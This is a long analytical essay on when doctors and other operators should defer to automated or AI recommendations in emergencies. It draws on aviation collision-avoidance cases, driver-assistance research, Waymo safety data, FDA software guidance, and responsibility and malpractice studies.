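A doctor and an AI can each give an answer in seconds, but an emergency may not leave time to compare their reasons. Millar and Kerr think the case for following the AI is strongest in these situations. Even if the AI explains its recommendation, the doctor may not be able to evaluate the explanation before deciding, and would then have only the AI's track record to go on.

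They also use hurried disagreements as a stand-in for deeper ones. They expect that an AI may someday give reasons that a panel of human experts still disputes after careful study, and they think time-sensitive cases come close to that situation for now. But in a hurry, one side's reasons may be plainly better and nobody has had time to look, whereas after careful study everyone knows the reasons on both sides and still disagrees. A few more minutes or some preparation could therefore settle a hurried disagreement.

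### What a doctor can know in ten seconds

Millar and Kerr are right about reasons that take a long time to explain or check, but some take almost no time. A mislabelled electrocardiogram, for example, takes a second to spot. The doctor in the rural hospital may also know that the scanner broke down an hour ago, which makes the AI's recommendation to scan first much worse than it looks.

The AI can have a short, decisive reason too, such as an old scan that showed a widened aorta. Putting this fact at the top of the screen might change the doctor's mind faster than a full explanation would.

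A hospital can also compare reasons in advance, by listing the findings that justify giving the clot-dissolving drug against the AI's advice. During the emergency, the doctor then only has to check for those findings, and the results will show over time how well the rule works.

Preparation covers only disagreements that somebody foresaw. If the doctor has no decisive fact and no rule applies, Millar and Kerr's argument is hard to reject, as long as mistakes in the AI's record are weighted by how much harm they do.

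### What a minute of review costs

In an earlier example, a doctor overrode the AI for 8 patients in 100, was right about 6 of them, and so raised the number of correct decisions from 90 to 94. That calculation ignored the time she took. Suppose each minute of delay loses 1 percent of the benefit of a correct decision. After *t* minutes, review is still worthwhile only if

94 × (1 − 0.01*t*) > 90,

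which means that *t* must be less than about 4.3 minutes. More generally, if the AI alone is right in a share *a* of cases, review raises this to *r*, and each minute loses a share *k* of the benefit, review pays only while

*t* < (1 − *a* / *r*) / *k*.

With the same 90 and 94 percent, the limit varies enormously with the speed of the emergency.

| Benefit lost through delay | Review stops paying after |
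| --- | --- |
| **2% an hour** | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| **1% a minute** | 4.3 minutes |
| **10% a minute** | 26 seconds |
| **10% a second** | 0.4 seconds |

The first rate is close to that of untreated aortic tears, which early on kill 1 to 2 percent of patients an hour, and it leaves time to phone a cardiologist. At the last rate, a human can't help. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) puts the lag between the human nervous system and the muscles at about half a second. Both situations are "time-sensitive", but they call for very different rules.

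The 4.3-minute limit applies if every patient waits for the review. If the doctor and the AI work at the same time, the 66 patients they agree about don't have to wait. Among the other 34, the AI alone would be right about 27, and the doctor's review would raise this to 31. Review is then worthwhile if it takes up to about 12.9 minutes, because only the patients who might benefit from it have to wait. Any third opinion would have to fit within the same limit.

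In the rural hospital, the doctor and the AI disagree about whether to wait, so waiting while they compare reasons means following one side's recommendation. In the earlier example, giving the drug to a patient with a tear was nine times as harmful as making a heart attack patient wait for it, so anyone who put the chance of a tear above 10 percent should have ordered the scan. If the scan takes twice as long and the harm of waiting doubles, the threshold rises to 2/11, or about 18 percent. A doctor who puts the chance at 15 percent should therefore hold the drug if the scanner is free but give it if a long queue doubles the wait. The doctor probably knows about the queue, but the AI may not.

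### A driver who hasn't braked

Sometimes the human has failed to respond rather than disagreed with the machine. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, the engineers Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory to ask when a car's computer should take over from its driver. In their first case, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver doesn't brake. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself.

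The computer has to judge both the road and the driver, and it can be wrong about either. Let *s* be the chance that it recognises a real hazard, *n* the chance that it recognises that the driver has done nothing, and *w* the chance that a warning makes the driver brake in time. If the computer's two kinds of error are independent, the chance of preventing a crash is

- *s* × *n* × *w* with a warning, and
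- *s* × *n* with automatic braking.

Automatic braking prevents at least as many crashes as a warning does, because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. If *s* is 95 percent, *n* is 99 percent and *w* is 80 percent, automatic braking prevents about 94 percent of the crashes and a warning prevents about 75 percent.

But the computer may also see a hazard where there is none. This is equally likely under either arrangement, but a false warning is only annoying, while sudden braking on a clear road may cause the car behind to crash into it. Inagaki and Sheridan describe this difference without putting a price on it. We can add one. Let *p* be the chance that the hazard is real when the computer intervenes, *H* the harm of the crash and *F* the harm of braking for nothing. If a false warning does no harm, and braking always prevents the crash when the hazard is real, the computer should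 brake when

*p* × (1 − *w*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Suppose a crash is 100 times as harmful as braking for nothing, and *p* is the probability that a crash is coming. If drivers heed 80 percent of warnings in time, the computer should brake whenever *p* is above about 5 percent. If they heed 98 percent, it should brake only when *p* is above about 33 percent. So the case for letting a machine act depends heavily on how well people respond to its warnings, as well as on how often it is right.

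A computer that waits can gather more information and raise fewer false alarms, but the driver then has less time to respond to a warning. So a system that only warns can't wait until its judgment is almost certain to be right, as a system that acts for itself can.

### A driver who is about to do the wrong thing

Inagaki and Sheridan's other case is closer to a disagreement between experts. A driver is about to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind in the next lane. The computer infers the driver's intention, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror. It can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel, or briefly ignore the driver's steering. Inagaki and Sheridan call stiffening the wheel *soft protection* because a determined driver can still turn it. They call ignoring the driver's steering *hard protection*.

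Hard protection prevents the most crashes, for the same reason that automatic braking does. It is also the worst option when the computer is wrong, since it blocks a safe lane change. The computer is more likely to be wrong here than with braking because it has to guess what the driver intends, whereas it can easily detect whether a foot is on the brake.

In driving simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but didn't fully accept hard protection, which blocks a driver's action. The computer never made a mistake, so bad experiences with it can't explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. Drivers' willingness to accept a system doesn't show that it is the safest one.

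The same distinction applies in a hospital. An AI that orders a chest scan because a busy doctor hasn't answered its message is like the car that brakes. Locking the drug cabinet after the doctor has decided to give the drug is like ignoring the steering wheel, and the AI needs much stronger evidence to do it. With soft protection, the cabinet would open once the doctor confirmed that she had considered a torn aorta. This takes a few seconds and still lets her act on a fact the AI lacks.

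### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

Aviation has decades of experience with machines that contradict people in emergencies. The machines in the following cases apply fixed rules and are far narrower than current AI, but they raise the same question of authority, and investigators have examined their failures closely.

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which tracks signals from nearby aircraft. When two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane approached each other at the same altitude over southern Germany. An air traffic controller noticed the danger late and ordered the Tupolev to descend. The aviation journalist David Learmount described the sequence of events using the flight recorders and the controller's tapes.

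| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| **43** | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend, and its crew starts to do so within 7 seconds |
| **36** | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and the Boeing's crew obeys |
| **29** | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev, and its crew acknowledges it |
| **8** | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

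One of the Tupolev's crew said, "It says 'climb'", and another replied, "He is guiding us down", according to the cockpit record published by the German accident investigators, BFU. Both planes kept descending and collided near Überlingen. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* records that all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died.

The Tupolev's crew had no clear international rule to follow. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that US regulations already required pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, did not address the question. The investigators, as quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, called the rules "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". They also criticised the Swiss air traffic company for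 letting one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

The near-collision of two Japan Airlines planes carrying 677 people in January 2001 had been a warning. It happened after a trainee controller's instruction contradicted the collision-avoidance system, TCAS. Albright reports that the planes missed each other by 35 feet.

ICAO now explicitly requires pilots to follow a TCAS advisory immediately, even if a controller has ordered something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

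The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. They would have been safe if both crews had followed TCAS. If both had followed the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level, and they would probably have missed each other. Any clear rule that both crews knew would probably have saved them that night, whether it favored the controller or TCAS.

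In the last minute, TCAS still has a better claim to authority than the controller. The systems on the two aircraft exchange information directly, while a controller may be busy with other planes, and the one on duty that night couldn't see the advisories on his screen. According to the investigators' report, quoted by FlightGlobal, the only procedure the design of TCAS allows after an advisory is to follow it. A crew that ignores its advisory also defeats the one given to the other plane.

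This argument for a blanket rule applies only partly to medicine. A doctor who overrides an AI doesn't usually make another doctor's correct decision dangerous. But the argument does apply within an emergency team, where a nurse might prepare the drug on one recommendation while a porter takes the patient to the scanner on the other. The team needs to know whose recommendation to follow, even if it is sometimes the worse one.

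### Pulling up at the last second

The US Air Force has given its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System more authority than TCAS, which normally leaves the flying to the pilots. F-16 pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost track of which way is up, or have passed out during a hard turn. DefenceTalk reports 34 such accidents and 24 deaths in the Air Force's F-16s between 1992 and 2004. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls it up.

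The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots, the first during a steep strafing attack. A programme manager quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine said it took over "at the very last possible second". Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* now credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory also expects the system to be able to prevent 98 percent of these crashes.

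A count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups, so it is only a partial track record. But these pilots were almost certainly in danger. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in the air and survived because of the system.

Acting so late nearly eliminates real disagreements. Early in a dive, the pilot may have a good reason to keep going, but a pilot who hasn't pulled up a second before impact has almost certainly misjudged the situation or is unable to act. Inagaki and Sheridan describe this advantage of waiting, which the system has only because it doesn't need the pilot to respond.

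The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. An unconscious pilot can't use the override, so it doesn't make the system less effective in the cases where the system is most valuable. A conscious but disoriented pilot could still override the system wrongly.

### One faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case of a machine that had too much authority. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The plane had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

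The pilots could counter each push with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again a few seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to cut the power to the motor that adjusted the tail. The day before the first crash, a Lion Air crew flying the same plane with the same fault did this and landed safely. But crews had to diagnose the problem amid several other alarms, and Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the manual that pilots had at the time. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but by then the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't adjust the tail by hand.

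A long record of safe flights would not have revealed this weakness, because MCAS rarely acted on a normal flight. Its response to a failed sensor was what mattered, and a system's average record can contain almost no such cases. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and do nothing if they disagree. The new version also pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never so far that the pilots can't counter it by pulling back.

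### What separates the good takeovers from the bad

The F-16 system and the original MCAS could both move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval, but they differed in almost every other important way.

| | F-16 ground avoidance | Original MCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **What it relied on** | The jet's predicted path and a terrain map | One sensor at a time |
| **When it acted** | Just before a crash | Whenever the sensor showed too steep an angle |
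| **Effect of a false alarm** | An unwanted climb | A dive |
| **How the pilot could stop it** | A dedicated override | Counter each push, or diagnose the fault and cut the power |

Cummings argues that a task suits automation when uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. MCAS did not meet the second condition. A medical AI would have the same weakness if it locked the drug cabinet because of a single electrocardiogram, since a nurse can attach the electrodes in the wrong places. Repeating the tracing would guard against this error and takes a minute or two, a delay that most emergencies allow.

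A false alarm should also be less dangerous than a missed one, as an unwanted climb usually is. That is hard to arrange in the rural hospital, where giving the drug and withholding it can each kill the patient. Neither is obviously the cautious default, so the hospital can't rely on a default to make the AI's mistakes harmless.

An override must also work in practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can intervene only if they recognise the problem and have the means to correct it. The 737 pilots had the means, at least at first, but few ways to recognise the problem in time. A hospital that gives doctors sixty seconds to cancel a scan should therefore test whether a doctor busy with another patient can notice, understand and cancel the order in that time.

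Handing control back to the human whenever the sensors fail isn't always safe. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and the plane crashed. Cummings thinks they lacked the knowledge and experience to deal with the uncertainty. A doctor who has let an AI run the emergency department for years might be just as unprepared when the AI stops working.

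Cummings's more hopeful example is the US Airways flight that lost both engines in 2009. Neither the captain nor the plane's computers had authority over the whole emergency. The captain assessed an unusual situation and decided to land on the Hudson River instead of trying to reach an airport, while the computers made the fast, precise adjustments that helped keep the plane at the right speed and angle.

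### Cars with nobody to override them

Driverless taxis go further than any of these systems because they have no driver to take over. Waymo reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares the cars with human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city the cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
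| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Any injury** | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| **Serious injury or death** | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Pedestrian injuries fell even more than injuries overall. There were 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have had about 93.

Waymo produced these figures, but from crash reports it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data so others can check them. Waymo raises the human rate because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, and this adjustment favours its cars. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

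The figures don't apply to every kind of driving. Waymo's human comparison excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars operate only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The distance is also too short to compare deaths reliably. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so at that rate human drivers would cause only about three deaths over this distance.

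On these city streets, Waymo's system plainly meets Millar and Kerr's definition of an expert. But the data compare a machine alone with humans alone, so they can't show whether a human ready to grab the wheel would make the car safer. Researchers would need to count how often such a driver prevented a crash and how often one caused a crash by interfering. About half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and a human at the wheel could do little to prevent another car from hitting the Waymo from behind.

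Still, a human override is unlikely to help in the fastest cases. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 22 feet in the half second before a person's muscles respond, and the person needs more time to notice the danger and decide what to do. A person might help more with slower problems that don't require anyone to grab the wheel, such as a police officer waving traffic down a closed street.

### When the FDA thinks a doctor has no time to check

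The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide how a lack of time affects its regulation of medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from this exemption under the criterion that software must support a clinician's judgment without replacing it. The FDA's revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, moves the exclusion to the criterion about independent review. The stated reason is that a clinician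 facing an urgent decision "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the recommendation.

This makes no practical difference to most emergency software, which remains a device either way. The guidance gives the examples of an alarm for stroke or sepsis and software that uses electrocardiogram reports and blood tests to identify possible heart attacks. The AI in the rural hospital would be a device for the additional reason that it analyses the electrocardiogram itself.

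When software counts as a device, the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, often before anyone sells it. That status doesn't ban the software or require the doctor to have the last word. The FDA starts from the same observation as Millar and Kerr, that people in a hurry can't check a machine's reasons, and concludes that somebody should check the machine beforehand. The two conclusions are compatible. If doctors have to rely on a system's record in an emergency, that record needs to be good and to come from emergencies. The study of emergency patients in Boston, in which an AI had its widest lead over doctors at the first assessment, didn't test anyone under time pressure.

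The FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias, because people have no time to consider other information. That is plausible, but its guidance cites only one 2004 conference paper, by Cummings, to support it. Doctors in a hurry might instead ignore the machine and do what they usually do, as many people did in experiments that involved no emergency.

A bigger problem is that the FDA doesn't define "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. The guidance treats software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours as a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against similar software that predicts risk over a longer period. Some patients with a high 24-hour risk need treatment within minutes, but for others a doctor has hours to read the AI's reasons,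 examine the patient and call a colleague. A better test would compare how long a proper review takes with how quickly delay harms the patient.

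## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the doctor in the rural hospital has no time to check the AI's reasons, follows its recommendation, and the patient dies. The family will want somebody to explain what happened, take the blame if anyone deserves it, and perhaps pay. An AI can't feel ashamed and has no money of its own, so many people conclude that a human should have the last word. Parsons and Rodman are among them, and want a clinician to answer for each treatment decision.

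### Answering for a decision without making it

People often answer for decisions they didn't make. Pilots must follow an advisory from the plane's collision-avoidance system even against a controller's order, and the officials who wrote that rule can defend it or change it after a crash. In the same way, a hospital could tell its doctors to follow an AI's recommendations about chest pain, and its medical director could answer for the rule. Some argue that a human must make any decision that can kill a patient, because somebody must answer for it and an AI can't, but it doesn't follow that the person who answers for the decision must also make it.

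Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's view of delegating decisions to machines. If managers let a machine divide a hospital's budget among treatments and the division turns out badly, Di Nucci thinks they are as responsible as if they had made it themselves, because they chose to delegate it. Danaher replies that the choice to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting decision is not. The managers should at least have to show that they tested the machine and monitored its results, but that is different from being held responsible as if they had made its mistake themselves.

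Answering for a decision can mean several things. Danaher cites a European Commission report on driverless cars that lists five gaps in responsibility a machine might create. After an accident, there may be nobody to account for it publicly, take the blame or pay for the harm. There may also have been nobody who had a duty to prevent it, and nobody inclined to take responsibility. A hospital is better placed than a doctor to pay for harm and prevent it, since it has more money and can see how thousands of patients fared.

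The doctor has one advantage in that the family can find her, whereas responsibility for a hospital's rule can get lost among the committee that approved it, the company that sold the AI and the regulator that cleared it. That is a good reason to name one person who must answer for the rule, but no reason to let the doctor override it. The argument from accountability rules out giving an AI authority when no human will answer for that choice, but it doesn't settle who should decide about the patient.

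### The explanation paradox

Millar and Kerr imagine a lawsuit against a medical centre that ignored a human expert's correct diagnosis and followed an AI's wrong one, and whose patient suffered as a result. If a doctor had made the mistake, experts on each side would testify about how the doctor reached the diagnosis and whether it was sound. If nobody understands how the AI reached its diagnosis, the centre can offer only the AI's track record. Millar and Kerr call this a paradox because the evidence that justified relying on the AI leaves "no obvious evidentiary rationale" for what the AI did.

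The paradox mostly disappears if we separate justifying the decision to follow the AI from explaining the AI's recommendation. A doctor can justify following the AI because doing so helps more patients, even though there may be no explanation for a particular recommendation. Likewise, a doctor can justify prescribing acetaminophen without being able to explain why it failed one patient.

A track record may not fully answer even the first question. *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, describes a patient who accepts that the AI is better on average but claims to belong to a group that would have fared better with a human doctor. A hospital that knows only the AI's average performance can't answer this claim. A hospital that has checked the AI's results for different kinds of patient may be able to refute the claim or may have to concede it.

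Human experts' explanations aren't necessarily better than an AI's. Millar and Kerr say that an AI's explanations offer at best some insight into how it works, and that the same is true of people's explanations. A doctor who missed a torn aorta may sincerely say that the pain seemed typical of a heart attack, when the real reason was that she was tired. The bail judges who detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's violent offence presumably didn't give that as their reason.

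But an explanation can be useful to a court even if it doesn't reveal what caused the decision. If the doctor says there was no heart murmur, the nurse's notes may contradict her. If she never considered a tear, a few questions will probably reveal that. A hospital can make some of these checks possible for an AI by recording what information the AI had. It can also do something impossible with a doctor, which is to run the system again with the murmur added or removed, provided it has kept the same version.

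Lagioia and Contissa (2020), in *The Strange Case of Dr. Watson*, reply to Millar and Kerr that doctors and patients need explanations before anything goes wrong. A doctor needs to know whether the AI considered the patient's goals, or missed something it can't perceive, such as a smell. The patient needs reasons in order to decide whether to accept the treatment. Lagioia and Contissa therefore want doctors and AI to share authority, with doctors reviewing the AI's suggestions and adapting them where necessary. When the two disagree, though, this in effect lets the doctor decide.

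Their argument depends on explanations that help doctors judge the AI's advice, but the explanations in the chest X-ray experiment made no significant difference. A hospital shouldn't assume that doctors can check an AI's advice just because the AI gives reasons.

### "Epistemic enslavement"

If a doctor can't check the AI's reasons, she may not seem responsible for following it. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven defended this view in 1998, and Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, sets out his argument and criticises it. He calls people *epistemically enslaved* to an expert system when they have good reason to trust its claims but no way to assess them, and work under four conditions:

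- Nobody can follow everything the system is doing.
- They must decide quickly, without outside help.
- The system may contain errors.
- They therefore can't question it as they would question a human expert.

The doctor in the rural hospital fits this description. Van den Hoven reasons that people in her position can't judge for themselves what is true, so they can't decide for themselves what to do or fully justify their actions to others. He concludes that they aren't morally responsible if following the system leads to disaster.

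Rooksby first objects that this condition is too common to cancel responsibility. We also rely on mechanics and builders whose work we can't assess, though usually without the same time pressure. If depending on experts cancelled responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than we normally think.

Her second objection, which she considers more important, is that enslaved users still have choices. Suppose an air traffic controller sees a plane heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear. She may act on the computer's information without believing it, because it is usually more reliable than she is. If there is a crash, the controller can say that it was rational to defer, but not that she had to believe the computer. Users may also have a choice about how to act on a system's information. Rooksby takes from van den Hoven the case of French police officers who shot and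 killed a driver after a computer wrongly listed the car as stolen. Even if the officers couldn't have known about the error, they had no instruction from the computer to shoot.

A doctor who follows an AI with a better record can argue that deferring was rational, which is much the same defence as Millar and Kerr offer her. This is a justification, whereas van den Hoven offers an excuse. The doctor can accept responsibility for following the AI and still deny that she deserves blame, because she made the best choice available. The defence fails if she ignored a mislabelled electrocardiogram. It also doesn't cover a bad treatment she chose herself after the AI gave only a diagnosis.

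Van den Hoven still holds users partly responsible, because he thinks they have a duty to make sure beforehand that they can do their jobs without causing harm. Rooksby replies that one employee can't find software faults that the designers missed, and a junior one can hardly investigate whether her superiors are giving her accurate information. She would give the duty to the organisation, which can assign it to particular people and give them time for it. The child-welfare hotline case supports her view, since the staff didn't realise that the software was faulty.

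### Blame without control

Giving a human the last word can also mean that they get blamed for something they had little control over. Danaher describes Madeleine Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone*, named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In Elish's example, people blame the user of a self-driving system for an accident instead of the company, although the user had no say in the system's design. A doctor with sixty seconds to cancel an AI's order could end up in the same position if she was treating someone else at the time. The hospital could blame her for not cancelling the order because she formally had the final decision.

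Some doctors expect to be blamed if they trust a machine that turns out to be wrong. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a colleague who trusts a machine and whose patient then dies by suicide, and said it would be "still the psychiatrist's fault". That could be fair if the colleague had an hour to talk to the patient and didn't bother, but not if the system gave no warning and the colleague had no reason to suspect anything. Before a hospital holds doctors responsible for failing to override a system, it should show that they had the time and information to do so.

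Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap instead of looking for a human to fill it. His argument concerns *tragic choices*, in which moral claims conflict and every option leaves something wrong, as when two patients need the only ventilator. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty whatever she does, and others may blame her unfairly. If she hands the choice to another person, that person takes on the same burden. Present-day machines presumably don't suffer from making such choices, so delegating to one could spare everybody this guilt and blame, provided that people don't then insist on blaming a human. Danaher adds that the machine must be reliable, and that we shouldn't delegate so often that we lose the ability to make moral decisions ourselves.

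Danaher's argument doesn't apply to the woman with chest pain, because the right treatment would be clear if her doctor knew which disease she had. So it doesn't excuse a hospital whose AI misses a torn aorta. The argument might apply if two patients needed the only helicopter, but somebody would still have to answer for whether the AI was reliable enough to choose between them. Otherwise, a company or hospital could use the machine to hide its own part in the harm, which Danaher's critics call *agency laundering*.

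### What malpractice law encourages

The law gives doctors their own reasons to follow or reject an AI, and these don't always match the patient's interests.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Doctor follows the AI** | The patient gets the right treatment, and there is nothing to sue over | The patient suffers, and the doctor can point to the AI's record |
| **Doctor rejects the AI** | The patient suffers, and the AI's advice is evidence against the doctor | The patient gets the right treatment, and there is nothing to sue over |

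Lawsuits arise only when a doctor accepts bad AI advice or rejects good advice. Saving one patient by rejecting bad advice does not reduce her liability if she harms another by rejecting good advice.

Froomkin and colleagues predict that American malpractice law will increasingly push doctors to use AI. Courts compare a doctor's conduct with what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. Once an AI is demonstrably better at diagnosis, they argue, competent doctors will be expected to use it, and relying on human judgment alone will become risky. They say a doctor who overrides a much better AI will be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". Some states still let doctors defend themselves by showing that they followed the profession's custom, so the pressure will be weaker there until using AI becomes the custom.

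Following the AI also carries some legal risk. Froomkin and colleagues say that relying on a clearly ludicrous diagnosis could be negligent, and that a doctor who believes the AI's diagnosis is wrong has a duty to step in. They also suggest that doctors should arguably rely on a much better AI even when they think their own diagnosis is superior. These statements are compatible only if a doctor can distinguish a diagnosis she finds less likely than her own from one she finds implausible. That distinction is hard to make in an emergency, and a jury will judge her decision afterwards, already knowing which diagnosis was right.

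### What mock jurors think

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how ordinary Americans would judge such cases. Each of the 1,356 adults in the analysis read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

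| Average rating (higher is better for the doctor) | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Doctor gave the standard dose** | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| **Doctor gave five times the standard dose** | 5.09 | 3.87 |

The AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. So participants rated a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on an AI's advice more favorably than one who gave the standard dose against it. This result suggests that the law would not discourage doctors from following unusual but good advice from an AI, contrary to what legal scholars had feared.

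Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults and found a weaker version of the same pattern. The AI's agreement now added 0.42 points, and rejecting the unusual dose no longer scored significantly worse than accepting it. The question was worded slightly differently, so attitudes may have changed less than the scores did. They also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors gave a colleague 6.03 for accepting a recommendation of standard care and 5.31 for rejecting one. Doctors may therefore also favour colleagues who agree with the AI, at least when it recommends standard care.

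A 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI* is closer to a disagreement about diagnosis. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, gives the share who held the radiologist liable.

| | AI also missed it | AI had flagged it |
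| --- | --- | --- |
| **Brain bleed** | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| **Lung cancer** | 63.5% | 78.7% |

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that radiologists could be worse off legally if they miss something an AI correctly finds than if they miss it without using AI.

We can estimate how strongly such verdicts would push a doctor who cared only about her own legal risk. Let *q* be her chance of being right when she disagrees with the AI on a yes/no question. Suppose that the two possible mistakes are equally harmful, that patients are equally likely to sue over either, and that jurors decide as they did about the brain bleed. Rejecting the AI is then legally safer only when

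(1 − *q*) × 72.9 < *q* × 50.0,

which means that *q* must be more than about 59 percent. Patients would benefit whenever *q* was above 50 percent. So a doctor who is 55 percent likely to be right would protect herself by following the AI, at the patient's expense.

This push is fairly small and could even help patients, since experts' overrides are often right less than half the time. But jurors applied it without knowing how good the AI was. When the researchers disclosed that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share of jurors who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. Courts should hear such figures, but the jurors who heard this one may have been too lenient. If half of an AI's flags are correct, a flagged patient has an even chance of having a brain bleed, and a radiologist should look very carefully before dismissing the flag.

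A 2026 follow-up tested whether reading a scan twice helps the radiologist in court. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 percent of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it twice. The radiologist missed the bleed either way, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second reading helps patients. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict the outcome of real cases.

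In all these experiments the patient came to harm, and none includes a full trial with experts arguing on both sides. Tobia and colleagues also point out that most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

According to Berz (2026) in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, English law doesn't currently require doctors to follow an AI just because it is more accurate. Courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. Berz argues that rejecting an AI's advice could become negligent only if the AI is lawful to use for that patient, an institution such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance in England) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand its output in clinical terms. Even then,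 the doctor could reject the advice for a good reason.

Berz worries that an AI can improve average results while doing worse for a minority of patients. That is a good reason to demand results for each group, but a weaker argument for the third condition, because an AI could do well for every group and still be hard to interpret. A doctor who ignored such an AI would be taking a risk with the patient's health. Berz's point about records is stronger. English courts can hold missing evidence against whoever had a duty to keep it, so a hospital that failed to log an AI's output might not be able to benefit from the missing record.

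These rules assume that a doctor made the final decision. If an AI treats patients by itself, Froomkin and colleagues expect lawsuits to move from malpractice to product liability, which makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products. But as Millar and Kerr note, an AI can be wrong without having a defect the patient can point to.

Lawmakers haven't resolved who is liable for AI errors. In August 2026, Owens reported that the question remained "largely unaddressed" in the United States, although Utah was already letting AI renew prescriptions. That month the FDA published a discussion paper in which it considered assessing devices with generative AI much as we assess physicians. This could help decide which systems may treat patients, but not who pays when one is wrong. The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for injured people to prove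 their claims, but has since withdrawn it.

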